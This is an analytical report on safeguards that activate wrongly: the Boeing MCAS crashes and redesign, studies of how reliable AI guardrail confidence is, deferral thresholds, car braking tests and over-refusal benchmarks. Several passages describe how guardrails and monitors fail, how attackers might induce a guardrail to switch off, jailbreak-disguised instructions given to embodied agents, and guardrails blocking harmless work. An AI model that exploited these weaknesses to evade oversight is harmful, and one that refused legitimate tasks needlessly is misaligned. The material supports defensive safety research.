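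On 10 March 2019, just after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain partly corrected it, and MCAS activated again. This crew did use the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was already out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder shows two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that someone had turned the electric controls back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

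### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and classified this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, trim against it and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots faced one clear problem, whereas the real crews also had a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and several alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for the impact" of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing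 had assumed. Curran and colleagues add that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Boeing relied on pilots to cancel false activations of MCAS, so its estimate of the harm these could do depended on how well pilots would perform. Suppose a false activation does 1 unit of harm if the pilot promptly cancels it and 1,000 if not. If pilots cancel 99.9% of false activations, the average harm (F in the threshold formula) is about 2. If they cancel only 90%, it is about 101. The harm of a missed activation (M) may be small, because the stick shaker still warns a pilot near a stall, so let M be 1. MCAS should then act when the chance of danger exceeds about 67% at the 99.9% cancellation rate, but only when it exceeds about 99% at the 90% rate. A simulator test that makes the pilots' task too easy can therefore make an unsafe threshold look reasonable.

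The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a fault might produce. It also recommended systems that show pilots which action to take first. It compared the MAX crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognise that ice had blocked the speed sensors.

### The new rules

The FAA approved the redesign in November 2020, after more than 20 months in which airlines could not fly the MAX.

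| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Both |
| Response if readings differ by more than 5.5° | None | Switches off for the rest of the flight |
| Repeated activation | Possible each time the pilot trims while the reading stays high | One activation until the angle falls well below the threshold |
| Movement while the angle stays high | Up to 2.5° per activation, with no total limit | Up to 2.5° in total |
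| Pilot's ability to overcome it | Repeated activation could overpower the column | The column alone is always enough to keep the aircraft level |

The two sensors never agree perfectly, because they have mechanical tolerances and the air flows differently past each side of the nose. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees as a limit wide enough to allow for these differences and narrow enough to catch a dangerous error. The disagreement must last for a set time before MCAS switches off, so a brief disturbance does not disable it.

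If the readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other, the software takes the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. For example, if the previous result was 14 and the sensors now read 19 and 15, it uses 15. While the angle is rising, this means it uses the lower reading, so a single sensor that reads slightly high cannot trigger MCAS. But a sensor that reads slightly low can delay a needed activation until the true angle is up to 5.5 degrees above the threshold.

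The pairs of invented readings below show how the two versions differ. In these examples, the threshold is 17 degrees, the original MCAS uses the left sensor, and the angle was low when the pilot retracted the flaps.

| Left | Right | True angle | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 5° | 5° | Pushes the nose down, and again after each correction | Switches off for the rest of the flight |
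| 19° | 15° | 15° | Pushes the nose down | Does nothing, because it uses 15° |
| 20° | 19° | 19° | Pushes the nose down | Pushes the nose down once |
| 25° | 25° | 5° | Pushes the nose down, and again after each correction | Pushes the nose down once |

The first row has the same 20-degree gap as the Lion Air flights. In the last row both sensors are wrong by the same amount, so comparing them does not reveal the error. MCAS is still limited to one activation, and the pilot can overcome that activation with the column, so Boeing's limit on movement also protects against errors that MCAS cannot detect.

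Another limit applies if MCAS still activates several times. The software compares the stabiliser's position with where it was at the first activation, and disables MCAS before the stabiliser moves too far for the control column to counteract. The FAA does not expect this limit to be needed. Boeing also made each of the two flight control computers check the other's stabiliser commands. If the commands differ for a total of one second, one computer can block the other's.

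MCAS now relies on a single sensor only when the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other one. The risk is limited because an electrical fault identifies the broken sensor, whereas the software can't determine which sensor is wrong when two working ones disagree. To cause a false activation, the remaining sensor would have to fail independently on the same flight, and MCAS could still push the nose down only once.

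### Why MCAS can safely switch itself off

Switching MCAS off is acceptable mainly because the aircraft flies well without it. In flight tests, the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the requirements with and without MCAS. FAA evaluators who compared the MAX with the previous 737 in simulators found no difference in handling, even with MCAS switched off. US rules still require MCAS or something equivalent, because without it the control column is too easy to pull at high angles of attack. But a pilot is very unlikely to need the heavier column in the few hours left in the flight.

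The aircraft also has two trained pilots, who are already flying it by hand whenever MCAS can act, so they don't have to take over at short notice as a remote worker helping a robotaxi does. When MCAS switches off, a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" warning light comes on, but the pilots don't have to respond immediately.

When MCAS switches itself off during a flight, the system records the fault for mechanics. The FAA accepts the loss of MCAS for the rest of that flight, but it no longer allows an aircraft to take off with passengers if MCAS is not working. An AI developer could apply a similar rule to a guardrail that has switched itself off by setting a deadline to repair it.

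Other safeguards lack some of these advantages. If a misuse classifier switches itself off, there may be nobody reading the requests it would have blocked, and attackers may try to trigger the shutoff. A learned classifier also has no equivalent of the plane's second angle-of-attack vane to compare with, so it needs another way to estimate its uncertainty.

On the MAX, a faulty sensor can still set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that does not switch itself off. The shaker on that sensor's side may operate for the whole flight, although the aircraft is nowhere near a stall. The FAA considered letting pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker, and tested this in 42 simulator runs. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their seat belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling a wrong breaker nearby could also silence the shaker while creating other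 hazards that the pilots did not notice. The FAA decided that leaving the shaker on was safer than having pilots pull the breaker. Boeing could probably have provided a convenient off switch more easily if it had planned for a false stall warning from the start.

### How far the redesign still depends on pilots

The redesign leaves pilots fewer tasks to do quickly, but the FAA still had to check how they would respond to failures. This time it used four ordinary airline crews and simulated the causes of the failures as well as their effects. The scenarios included a vane that broke off during take-off, an error of 40 degrees, and an error too small to trigger the 5.5-degree limit. The FAA concluded that no failure of the system required exceptional skill or an immediate reaction. Four crews are a small sample, although the evaluation also drew on thousands of hours of other simulator and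 flight tests. The FAA required MAX pilots to practise these failures in a simulator.

Boeing also repaired an alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree. On the original MAX, this alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display of the angle of attack. It now works on every aircraft, but only when the sensors' readings differ by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. A difference of 7 degrees will therefore switch MCAS off without triggering the alert, and the pilots will see only the lights that report the loss of MCAS.

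### Testing the redesign in simulation

Curran and colleagues built replicas of both versions of MCAS from public information and ran them in a flight simulator with scripted pilots. They first gave one of the two sensors various errors, including a sudden jump, a constant offset and a gradual drift. The aircraft with the redesigned MCAS survived every test, while the original could cause a crash with any of these three errors.

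The redesign also cannot detect two sensors that are wrong in the same way. If each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on only one in 10 billion. But the sensors are exposed to the same weather and may have the same design flaws, so the true risk could be much higher. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer should make such a failure survivable. A safeguard without such a limit would need a second sensor that works in a different way.

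The study's other criticism is that Boeing now trusts the pilot too much. Curran and colleagues made the scripted pilot pull the nose up to 50 degrees and stall the aircraft. With the original MCAS, the aircraft recovered if the pilot began correcting the mistake within about 5.6 seconds. With the redesign, the limit was about 3.9 seconds, because MCAS would not activate a second time. According to the study, official guidance assumes that pilots respond within 3 seconds, but FAA handbooks describe reaction times of 4 seconds as common.

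This danger is plausible, but the simulation probably overstates it. In the simulation, the original MCAS activates again every 11 seconds while the angle stays high. The real one activated again during the same high-angle event only if the pilot had used the electric trim switches. A pilot who kept pulling on the column without using those switches would have triggered only one activation with either version, so the redesign may not have lost that pilot any time.

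The scripted pilot also represents real pilots poorly. In the tests of false activation, it waited five seconds, then turned the hand wheel, and could not save the aircraft after the original MCAS activated three times. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 activations using the electric switches. The study also states that the original MCAS had no cutoff switch, although the NTSB and the FAA describe one.

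Curran and colleagues propose a third version, SA-MCAS, which sometimes favours the pilot and sometimes the automatic system. It estimates the angle of attack in two ways from other flight data, and keeps the estimate only if the two results agree. It then discards any sensor reading too far from the estimate. If no reading remains, it does nothing, but if a remaining reading shows a stall, it can activate repeatedly, as the original could. In the simulations, it avoided false activations even when both sensors were wrong, and gave the pilot as much time to recover from a stall as the original did.

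The extra estimate is a sensible addition, and Boeing's 787 already has a similar system. Repeated activation is much harder to justify. It would help a pilot who has stalled the aircraft, but if the estimate and a sensor were both wrong, MCAS could again push the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing could add the estimate and keep the limit of one activation, which would catch more sensor errors without bringing back that danger.

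## Can a guardrail tell when it is unreliable?

The redesigned MCAS checks itself by comparing two vanes that measure the same angle. A guardrail that reads text has no second measurement to compare, and nobody supplies the right answers while it is running, so it needs some other sign that a verdict is probably wrong. Researchers have found several such signs. The better ones separate trustworthy verdicts from doubtful ones well enough to be useful, even on unfamiliar data, but they are much worse for estimating how many of the trusted verdicts are wrong. The sign that is easiest to obtain, the guardrail's own confidence, also tends to fail in the same conditions as the guardrail.

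### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A guardrail usually computes a probability for each possible verdict and gives the more probable one. That probability is its *confidence*. The guardrail is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that for every value c,

Pr(the verdict is right | confidence = c) = c.

Of the verdicts with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. To measure how far a guardrail falls short of this, researchers group N verdicts into bins of similar confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

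ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

where n is the number of verdicts in the bin. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 60% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

An operator can use confidence by choosing a threshold t, keeping the verdicts whose confidence is at least t and deferring the rest. (This is a threshold on confidence, not on the probability of danger.) *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast model for choosing among fixed options, gives the two standard measures of such a rule:

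coverage = verdicts kept / all verdicts

selective risk = wrong verdicts kept / verdicts kept.

Suppose 100 of a guardrail's 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If the operator keeps 700 verdicts, of which 35 are wrong, coverage (the share of verdicts kept) is 70% and selective risk (the error rate among those kept) is 5%, half the original error rate.

A guardrail can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. For example, if 1% of requests are harmful, a guardrail that calls every request harmless with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident whether it is right or wrong. A badly calibrated guardrail can still have useful confidence scores. If it has 99% confidence in all its right verdicts and 98% in all its wrong ones, an operator who sets t at 98.5% will keep every right verdict and no wrong one, but the operator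 needs labelled examples to find that value.

A developer can instead add "I don't know" to the answers a model may give. The model must learn when to use it during training, whereas an operator can move a threshold at any time. The extra option can also make the model worse at choosing among the other answers. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tested a small model that sorts network traffic by type of attack, and removing its "unknown" option raised its score for naming the type by up to 11 points.

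### Four signals

Using a guardrail's confidence takes no extra computation, because the guardrail already calculates it. But Pham and colleagues found that every public guardrail they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one format it had not been trained on, such as the log of an agent's actions. Accurate guardrails can also have unreliable confidence. In the comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate, but their confidence was less reliable than that of less accurate guardrails. The study also counts wrong verdicts given with confidence above 90%, which are the mistakes a confidence threshold is least likely to catch.

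*Distance from the training data* is another signal. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that uses it in *Trust The Typical*. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and used three language models to turn each into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. The guardrail flags a new prompt if few of the harmless prompts lie near it. It needs no harmful examples, so it can catch kinds of attack that its developers have never seen. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one test, it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts, while the best competing method flagged 75% of them.

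That comparison favours the method, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts and the offensive posts came from elsewhere, so a detector could score well by recognising where a text came from. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer needless refusals than older methods on a separate test of overblocking, which is better evidence. Still, treating unfamiliar text as dangerous is a poor rule for unusual but legitimate work. Hugging Face's attack log, for example, would presumably have been very different from 40,000 everyday prompts.

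Distance can instead serve as a warning that the guardrail may be wrong, whatever its verdict, but this works only sometimes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose among fixed options, for example to sort customer messages. It left distance out of its estimate of the risk of error because some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models answered some familiar-looking ones wrongly with high confidence.

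*Disagreement between models* is the closest equivalent to the second vane, and it has the same weakness, because it can't reveal a mistake that both models make. Guardrails trained on similar data probably share many mistakes. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding that fast decision models and larger AI judges make errors on the same items.

The fourth signal is *a second model's prediction of whether a verdict is right*. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes to make this prediction from a guardrail's internal activity. They used one probe for "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing harm, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something harmless. The system reverses a verdict if the probe estimates a less than 50% chance that it is right.

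With Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, agreement with an AI judge applying a written policy rose from 86% to 93%. The probes caught 70% of the unsafe items that the guardrail had passed, but the share of safe items blocked also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0%. On another dataset, the probes caught 35% of the missed items, and wrongful blocks fell.

Sandoval and Topcu also trained probes that received only the guardrail's confidence. These probes caught fewer of the missed items in all 12 comparisons, by 9 to 49 percentage points, because many misses were "safe" verdicts with high confidence. A guardrail's internal activity can therefore contain evidence of a mistake that is absent from its confidence. But only someone who runs the guardrail on their own computers can examine that activity. Customers of a commercial service usually see only the verdict.

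### CorrectGuard

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests how well a second model, the checker, can judge whether a guardrail's verdict is correct when it sees only the input and the verdict. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI services to customers whose contracts may forbid anyone to read their traffic. In those cases, an operator cannot check a sample of verdicts by hand. The researchers gave the checker labelled examples from public datasets and tested it on data it had not seen.

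The researchers used 13 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract information, and ordinary harmless requests. They tested the checker on each dataset in turn after preparing it with the other 12. This imitates the move from a laboratory to unfamiliar live traffic better than a random split, which would put examples from every dataset in both the preparation and test data.

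The results below are averages in which each dataset counts equally.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Harmless inputs blocked | Harmful inputs missed | Accuracy of the best checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 10% | 59% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 7% | 46% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 6% | 49% | 83% |

The last column shows how often the checker correctly judged whether the guardrail was right. A checker that marked every verdict correct would score the same as the guardrail, so the checker's gain is its accuracy minus the guardrail's. The gain was just over 25 percentage points for Granite Guardian and about 11 and 14 points for the other two guardrails.

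In every case the best checker was GPT-5.4, a large general model given instructions and ten labelled examples. Because a guardrail gives only two verdicts, judging one to be wrong amounts to giving the other. GPT-5.4 was therefore acting as a second, better guardrail, and much of the gain may come from its being a far more capable model. Smaller checkers, which an operator could afford to run on all traffic, helped less. The best fine-tuned checker, Phi-4, added about 15 points for Granite Guardian and 7 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly worse on the two stronger guardrails than trusting every verdict would have.

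The gains also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5.4 improved on blind trust in 11 of the 13 datasets with Granite Guardian, but in only six to eight with Qwen3Guard, depending on the instructions and examples. One reason is that a better guardrail makes fewer mistakes for a checker to find, so the checker's own false doubts cancel more of the benefit.

The two datasets with no improvement were llmail and openorca. Llmail comes from a competition in which attackers adapted their prompt injections to the defences, and openorca contains only harmless requests. Each was the only dataset of its category, so holding it out probably left the checker with few comparable examples. Improvement on openorca is also difficult because a guardrail that rarely blocks harmless requests is nearly always right there, so a checker can hardly do better than to agree with it.

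An operator needs a graded score to decide which verdicts to keep, but GPT-5.4 returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so Faulkner and colleagues used the smaller checkers. They pooled the test examples, sorted them by the checker's score, and calculated the error rate among the verdicts at the top of the list. With the best checker for each guardrail, they could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of verdicts at an observed error rate of 15%, and 23.8% to 36.1% at 10%. When they kept every verdict, 33% to 44% were wrong. The scores therefore helped separate correct verdicts from wrong ones on unfamiliar data, but reaching even a 15% error rate meant discarding about half of the verdicts or more.

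The researchers could see how far down the list the error rate reached 15% only because they knew the right answers. An operator who cannot read the traffic cannot find that point from the scores. Even the best-calibrated checker had an ECE of more than 20 points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend their method for ranking verdicts, not for estimating a guardrail's accuracy.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

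Operators usually set the threshold on test data and then apply it to live traffic. Pham and colleagues tried this with two versions of a small guardrail, and added a calibration step to the training of one. This step presented the same case in several formats, such as a single request and an agent's log, and penalised the guardrail when its confidence did not match how reliably it classified the case across formats. It penalised overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

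For each version, they chose a threshold that kept at least 80% of verdicts on their development data. They then applied each threshold to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules.

| Benchmark | Kept, without calibration | Kept, with calibration | F1 on kept verdicts, without | F1 on kept verdicts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agents' logs) | 34% | 73% | 88 | 75 |
| PolicyGuardBench (breaches of a stated policy) | 42% | 78% | 80 | 67 |
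| DynaBench (rules that change from case to case) | 41% | 76% | 85 | 82 |

With the uncalibrated version, an operator who had hired reviewers for 20% of the traffic would have had to send them 58% to 66%. Calibration kept the share close to 20%. The calibrated version was less accurate on the verdicts it kept, but it also kept many more of the difficult ones, so the table doesn't show which version would be more accurate if both kept the same share of verdicts. The experiment tested only new formats, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the calibration would hold for new kinds of danger.

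A threshold can also accept too many wrong detections. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied software that finds cars in laser scans of a road and discards its more uncertain detections. With a threshold chosen in clear weather, about 9% of the accepted detections in an average scan were wrong. In rain, the same threshold brought that figure to 17%. The uncertainty measure separated right from wrong detections as well as before, but the software made more wrong detections in rain, and they were spread differently over the scans. However, successive scans show nearly the same scene, and when Patel and Jung treated each recording as a single independent sample, they had too few to determine whether a threshold still kept errors within its limit.

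Statistical methods can certify a threshold, but only for data like those used to choose it. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds to keep the error rate within 10%, then changed the data. The certified system exceeded 10% in three to five of 27 tests, compared with five to 15 when they used plain confidence. They state that no guarantee is possible for a change that is new to the system.

### When confidence fails with the classifier

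A classifier computes its classification and its confidence from the same internal features, so an unfamiliar input that distorts those features can distort both. For example, a guardrail that has learned to associate exploit code with attackers will probably classify an incident responder's log as an attack with high confidence, because the log contains so much exploit code. The guardrail's confidence is low near the boundary between its categories, but an unfamiliar input can land on the wrong side and far from the boundary, where its confidence is high.

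Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this effect in classifiers of satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 pretrained models on four datasets and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Confidence did not fall nearly as far, so almost every model became overconfident.

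The researchers then deferred the 10% of images about which each model was least confident. This raised accuracy on the remaining images when the images were clean, but the benefit shrank to about zero as image quality fell. For a few models, deferral slightly lowered accuracy because the deferred answers were right more often than the ones kept.

Part of this decline follows from the lower accuracy itself. At 84% accuracy, deferring 10% of the answers, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy among the rest to about 93% (84/90). At 15% accuracy, it would raise accuracy only to about 17%, because most of the remaining answers would still be wrong. But a separate measure, which compares the whole ranking with an ideal one, also got much worse. This happened even under motion blur, where the models were still right about half the time and good deferral could have helped a lot.

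These are image classifiers, not guardrails, and the damage to the images was artificial. Santillana's work on network attacks is closer to a guardrail's task, and its results were similar. When the test traffic came from later days and included a family of attacks absent from training, the ECE rose from 4 to 40 points for every method tested, though the ranking was partly preserved.

The usual fixes did little for the satellite models. *Temperature scaling*, which adjusts all confidences using one number fitted on clean data, left the calibration error under cloud almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat. A more elaborate statistical classifier roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest replacing the model's confidence with signals from its internal representation, such as distance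 from the training examples, but they did not test whether this works.

### Watching the traffic as a whole

A change that can't be detected from one verdict may be detectable across thousands. Sandoval and Topcu used their probes as an alarm by counting how many recent verdicts looked likely to be wrong. They tested it on Llama Guard 3 by gradually mixing a new category of harmful content into its traffic, with ten runs for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new content had reached 11.5% of the traffic. At the rate they added it, roughly 400 such items had arrived by then. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs in which nothing had changed.

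An operator can also compare the mix of recent verdicts with the usual mix. Saeed and colleagues found that this detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each category was. Monitors of confidence and distance had missed these changes because each item looked ordinary and only the proportions were new. But counting a guardrail's blocks will not reveal attacks that it passes as safe, so this check works best alongside an estimate of missed harm.

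An alarm only shows that something has changed. To repair the probes, Sandoval and Topcu needed correct labels for a median of 600 recent items, and the repair succeeded in 79 of 100 cases. An operator whose contracts forbid reading the traffic could not collect those labels in the usual way.

### A million decisions a day

Suppose a service makes 1,000,000 guardrail decisions a day and achieves the best of the CorrectGuard results.

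| Rule | Kept | Sent to another decision-maker | Errors among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000,000 | 0 | 330,000 |
| Accept 15% risk | 520,000 | 480,000 | 78,000 |
| Accept 10% risk | 361,000 | 639,000 | 36,100 |

At 15% risk, 480,000 decisions a day need another decision-maker. If people spend 30 seconds on each, the work takes 4,000 hours a day, or 500 people on eight-hour shifts. A sudden change in the traffic could overload them, as the power cut overloaded Waymo's remote workers. If a stronger model decides 95% of the cases, the remaining 24,000 take 200 hours, or 25 people. The stronger model will also make mistakes. In the CorrectGuard tests, GPT-5.4 got roughly one verdict in five or six wrong.

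Real traffic would probably produce fewer errors than this. Most of the guardrails' mistakes were missed attacks, and the test datasets contain many attacks, while most live requests are harmless.

The remaining 78,000 errors are easy to overlook because they are among the verdicts the operator has decided to trust. Selective risk also weights missed and false activations equally. With M = 100 and F = 1, if 1% of those errors are missed activations, that 1% does about as much harm as the other 99%. An operator should therefore measure the risk separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and require a higher score before trusting whichever kind would do more harm if wrong.

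### Choosing a response to doubt

When a verdict falls below the threshold, the request still needs a response. Suppose the best available estimate of the chance of danger is 10%. The table compares five responses, using invented figures for the share of harm from a real danger that each prevents and the harm each causes relative to a wrongful block (F). The last three columns give the expected harm.

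| Response | Danger prevented | Harm to a harmless user | Ordinary day (M = 100, F = 1) | Emergency (M = 100, F = 50) | Emergency, catastrophic danger (M = 100,000, F = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 100% | F | 0.9 | 45 | 45 |
| Allow and log | 20% | None | 8 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Limit the action | 90% | 20% of F | 1.2 | 10 | 1,009 |
| Use a weaker model | 95% | 30% of F | 0.8 | 14 | 514 |
| Ask a person | 100% | 40% of F | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |

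(Asking a person delays dangerous requests as well, so the table charges that cost to every request.)

No single response is best in every column. On an ordinary day, a review does little harm and allowing the request is the worst choice. In the emergency, the order nearly reverses because waiting and blocking do much more harm. When the danger is catastrophic, only blocking and review are acceptable, even though wrongful blocks do just as much harm as in the ordinary emergency.

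The percentages depend heavily on the system. Logging prevents harm only if someone reads the log in time and can undo what happened, so it suits a mistaken edit to a document much better than the release of a dangerous recipe. Limiting the action suits agents, which can often continue with part of a task. An agent might read files and draft a change but wait for approval before deleting anything or sending data outside the company. Switching to a weaker model helps if the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability and the weaker one will answer. Hugging Face's responders got refusals from both Fable and an Opus model.

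The table also assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If reviewers let through one dangerous request in 100, the expected harm of review in the last column rises from 20 to 120, and blocking becomes the better choice. Human review is not an adequate fallback for a catastrophic danger if the reviewer is tired or rushed.

An adversary may also try to induce doubt, so where a miss would be catastrophic, a guardrail that withdraws must not leave the request permitted by default. A low score means the verdict may be wrong, not that the request is harmless. With M = 100,000 and F = 50, the threshold formula allows a request only if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 2,000, and a guardrail whose estimates have become unreliable cannot show that the chance is that low. It can still hand the decision to a stronger system or a person with the authority to block. If neither is available,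 or the queue is full, the request should stay blocked until one has examined it.

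## How to test a safeguard for harmful activation

Most safeguard tests measure how often the safeguard misses a danger. A test for harmful activation puts the safeguard in situations where it should do nothing, or respond more mildly than usual, and measures the damage if it does more than that. US car regulations include a simple test of this kind.

### A brake test that a car passes by not braking

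An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when it detects that the car is about to hit something. In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which sets minimum performance for these systems in cars and light trucks. Most of the standard concerns braking when it is needed, but it also includes two scenarios in which the car must not brake hard. A car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind, and in 2022 NHTSA opened investigations into complaints that some Hondas and Teslas were braking for no reason.

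In one test scenario, the car drives over a steel plate 3.7 metres long and 2.5 centimetres thick, like those road crews lay over holes. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run both scenarios with and without manual braking.

| | Braking when needed | Not braking when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Stopped, slower and braking cars; pedestrians crossing, standing or walking along the road | Steel plate; gap between two stationary cars |
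| Speed | 10 to 100 km/h, depending on the scenario | 80 km/h |
| Light | Daylight, and darkness for some pedestrian tests | Daylight |
| To pass | The car must not touch the other car or the pedestrian dummy | The system must add less than 0.25 g to any manual braking |

These figures come from eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the rule. The rule forbids false braking only at 0.25 g or more. Braking just under that limit is allowed, though it would slow a car by nearly 9 km/h every second and a driver would certainly notice it.

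The standard also requires the system to check itself continuously, including for anything that blocks a sensor. The system must warn the driver visually if it detects a malfunction or reduces its performance below what the standard requires. But the standard's current text has no procedure for testing whether it does this.

Carmakers do not have to comply yet, and most have until September 2029. In its press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031 because the technology had improved more slowly than expected. The proposal would also add the missing procedure for testing malfunction warnings. NHTSA is asking the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

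The carmakers' trade group sued to repeal the rule in January 2025 (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025), and the court put the case on hold the following month (Nelson Mullins, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Safety campaigners oppose the delay, which one group called "an unnecessary delay" that endangers everyone on the road (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). Nearly all new light vehicles already have automatic braking under a voluntary agreement (IIHS, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026), so the delay affects how well the brakes must work, including when they must stay off, more than how many cars have them.

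### What two scenarios cannot show

Testers run both false-braking scenarios on a dry, nearly level track in clear weather, with clean sensors and no low sun ahead. The route can't go under a bridge or overhead sign, and only the dummy cars can be within 7.4 metres of the car's path. A car could therefore pass the tests and still brake needlessly for a bridge, a shadow, a plastic bag or heavy rain. Neither scenario includes a pedestrian standing safely at the kerb, although much of the standard is about braking for pedestrians. The system has to work at up to 145 km/h, but testers check for false braking only up to 80 km/h.

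The standard also does not test false braking and sensor faults together. A partly blocked sensor might make false braking more likely, but the tests require clean sensors and cannot take place while the malfunction warning is on.

Running each of the two scenarios with and without manual braking gives four combinations. If a car had a random one-in-ten chance of braking falsely on each run, it would still pass four runs about 66% of the time (0.9^4). A test like this can catch a car that always brakes for steel plates, but it will often miss a rare error.

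Even so, a small fixed test is useful because laboratories can repeat it, manufacturers know what they have to achieve, and a failure is hard to dispute. Its main weakness is that an engineer can tune the software to recognise a steel plate without making it any better at ignoring other harmless objects. A regulator could reduce this problem by adding a few unannounced scenarios and changing them every year.

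### Prompts that look alike

Researchers test guardrails for false activation in a similar way, with harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest (2023), the set of trap questions from the first section, has 250 harmless prompts and a set of dangerous ones for contrast. A pair might be "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" and "How do I shoot a person at night?" A guardrail that reacts to the word "shoot" blocks both, so it gets half of the prompts right. If the tester counts a pair only when both decisions are right, the guardrail scores zero, which better reflects its inability to tell the two prompts apart.

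XSTest became popular because it is short and the mistakes it reveals are easy to understand, but it covers only single questions, and developers have had three years to train on it. It also tests only whether a safeguard misreads a request. To find other kinds of harm, a tester can send the same request in different circumstances, such as an attack log sent once on a quiet day and again during a simulated break-in.

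A test should also consider what the model would have done without the safeguard. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) added matching images to XSTest prompts and gave them to a model that accepts both text and pictures. Several guardrails made the model refuse substantially more often, which Li and Zhan attribute to the common practice of judging only the request. If the model would have declined a dangerous request anyway, or answered it with a warning, the guardrail's block prevents no harm. Their own guardrail uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be harmful. Testers with an ordinary guardrail can still record how the model answers without it, and count a block as useful only if that answer is dangerous.

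### Counting finished tasks

An agent takes many actions to complete one task, so a guardrail with a modest error rate per action can wrongly flag most tasks. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guardrail flagged two thirds of the runs in which agents had followed the rules. Each run had about 15 actions, and one false alarm was enough to flag the whole run. If false alarms were independent, an error rate of about 7% per action would produce this result (1 − 0.93^15 ≈ 0.66).

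Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured completed tasks directly in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, published in October. An *embodied agent* is an AI system that controls a body, usually a robot. The researchers tested six guardrails, some in several versions, on an agent doing household tasks in a simulated home. The agent received 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, such as instructions that would start a fire. The researchers disguised the dangerous instructions with five jailbreak methods. The results below are for GPT-4o as the agent's planner.

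| Guardrail | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64.77% | 47.74% |
| AgentSpec | 3.36% | 63.76% | 35.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the plan and an image | 11.71% | 57.86% | 34.11% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the plan only | 21.67% | 53.00% | 21.18% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan only | 31.10% | 45.82% | 19.62% |
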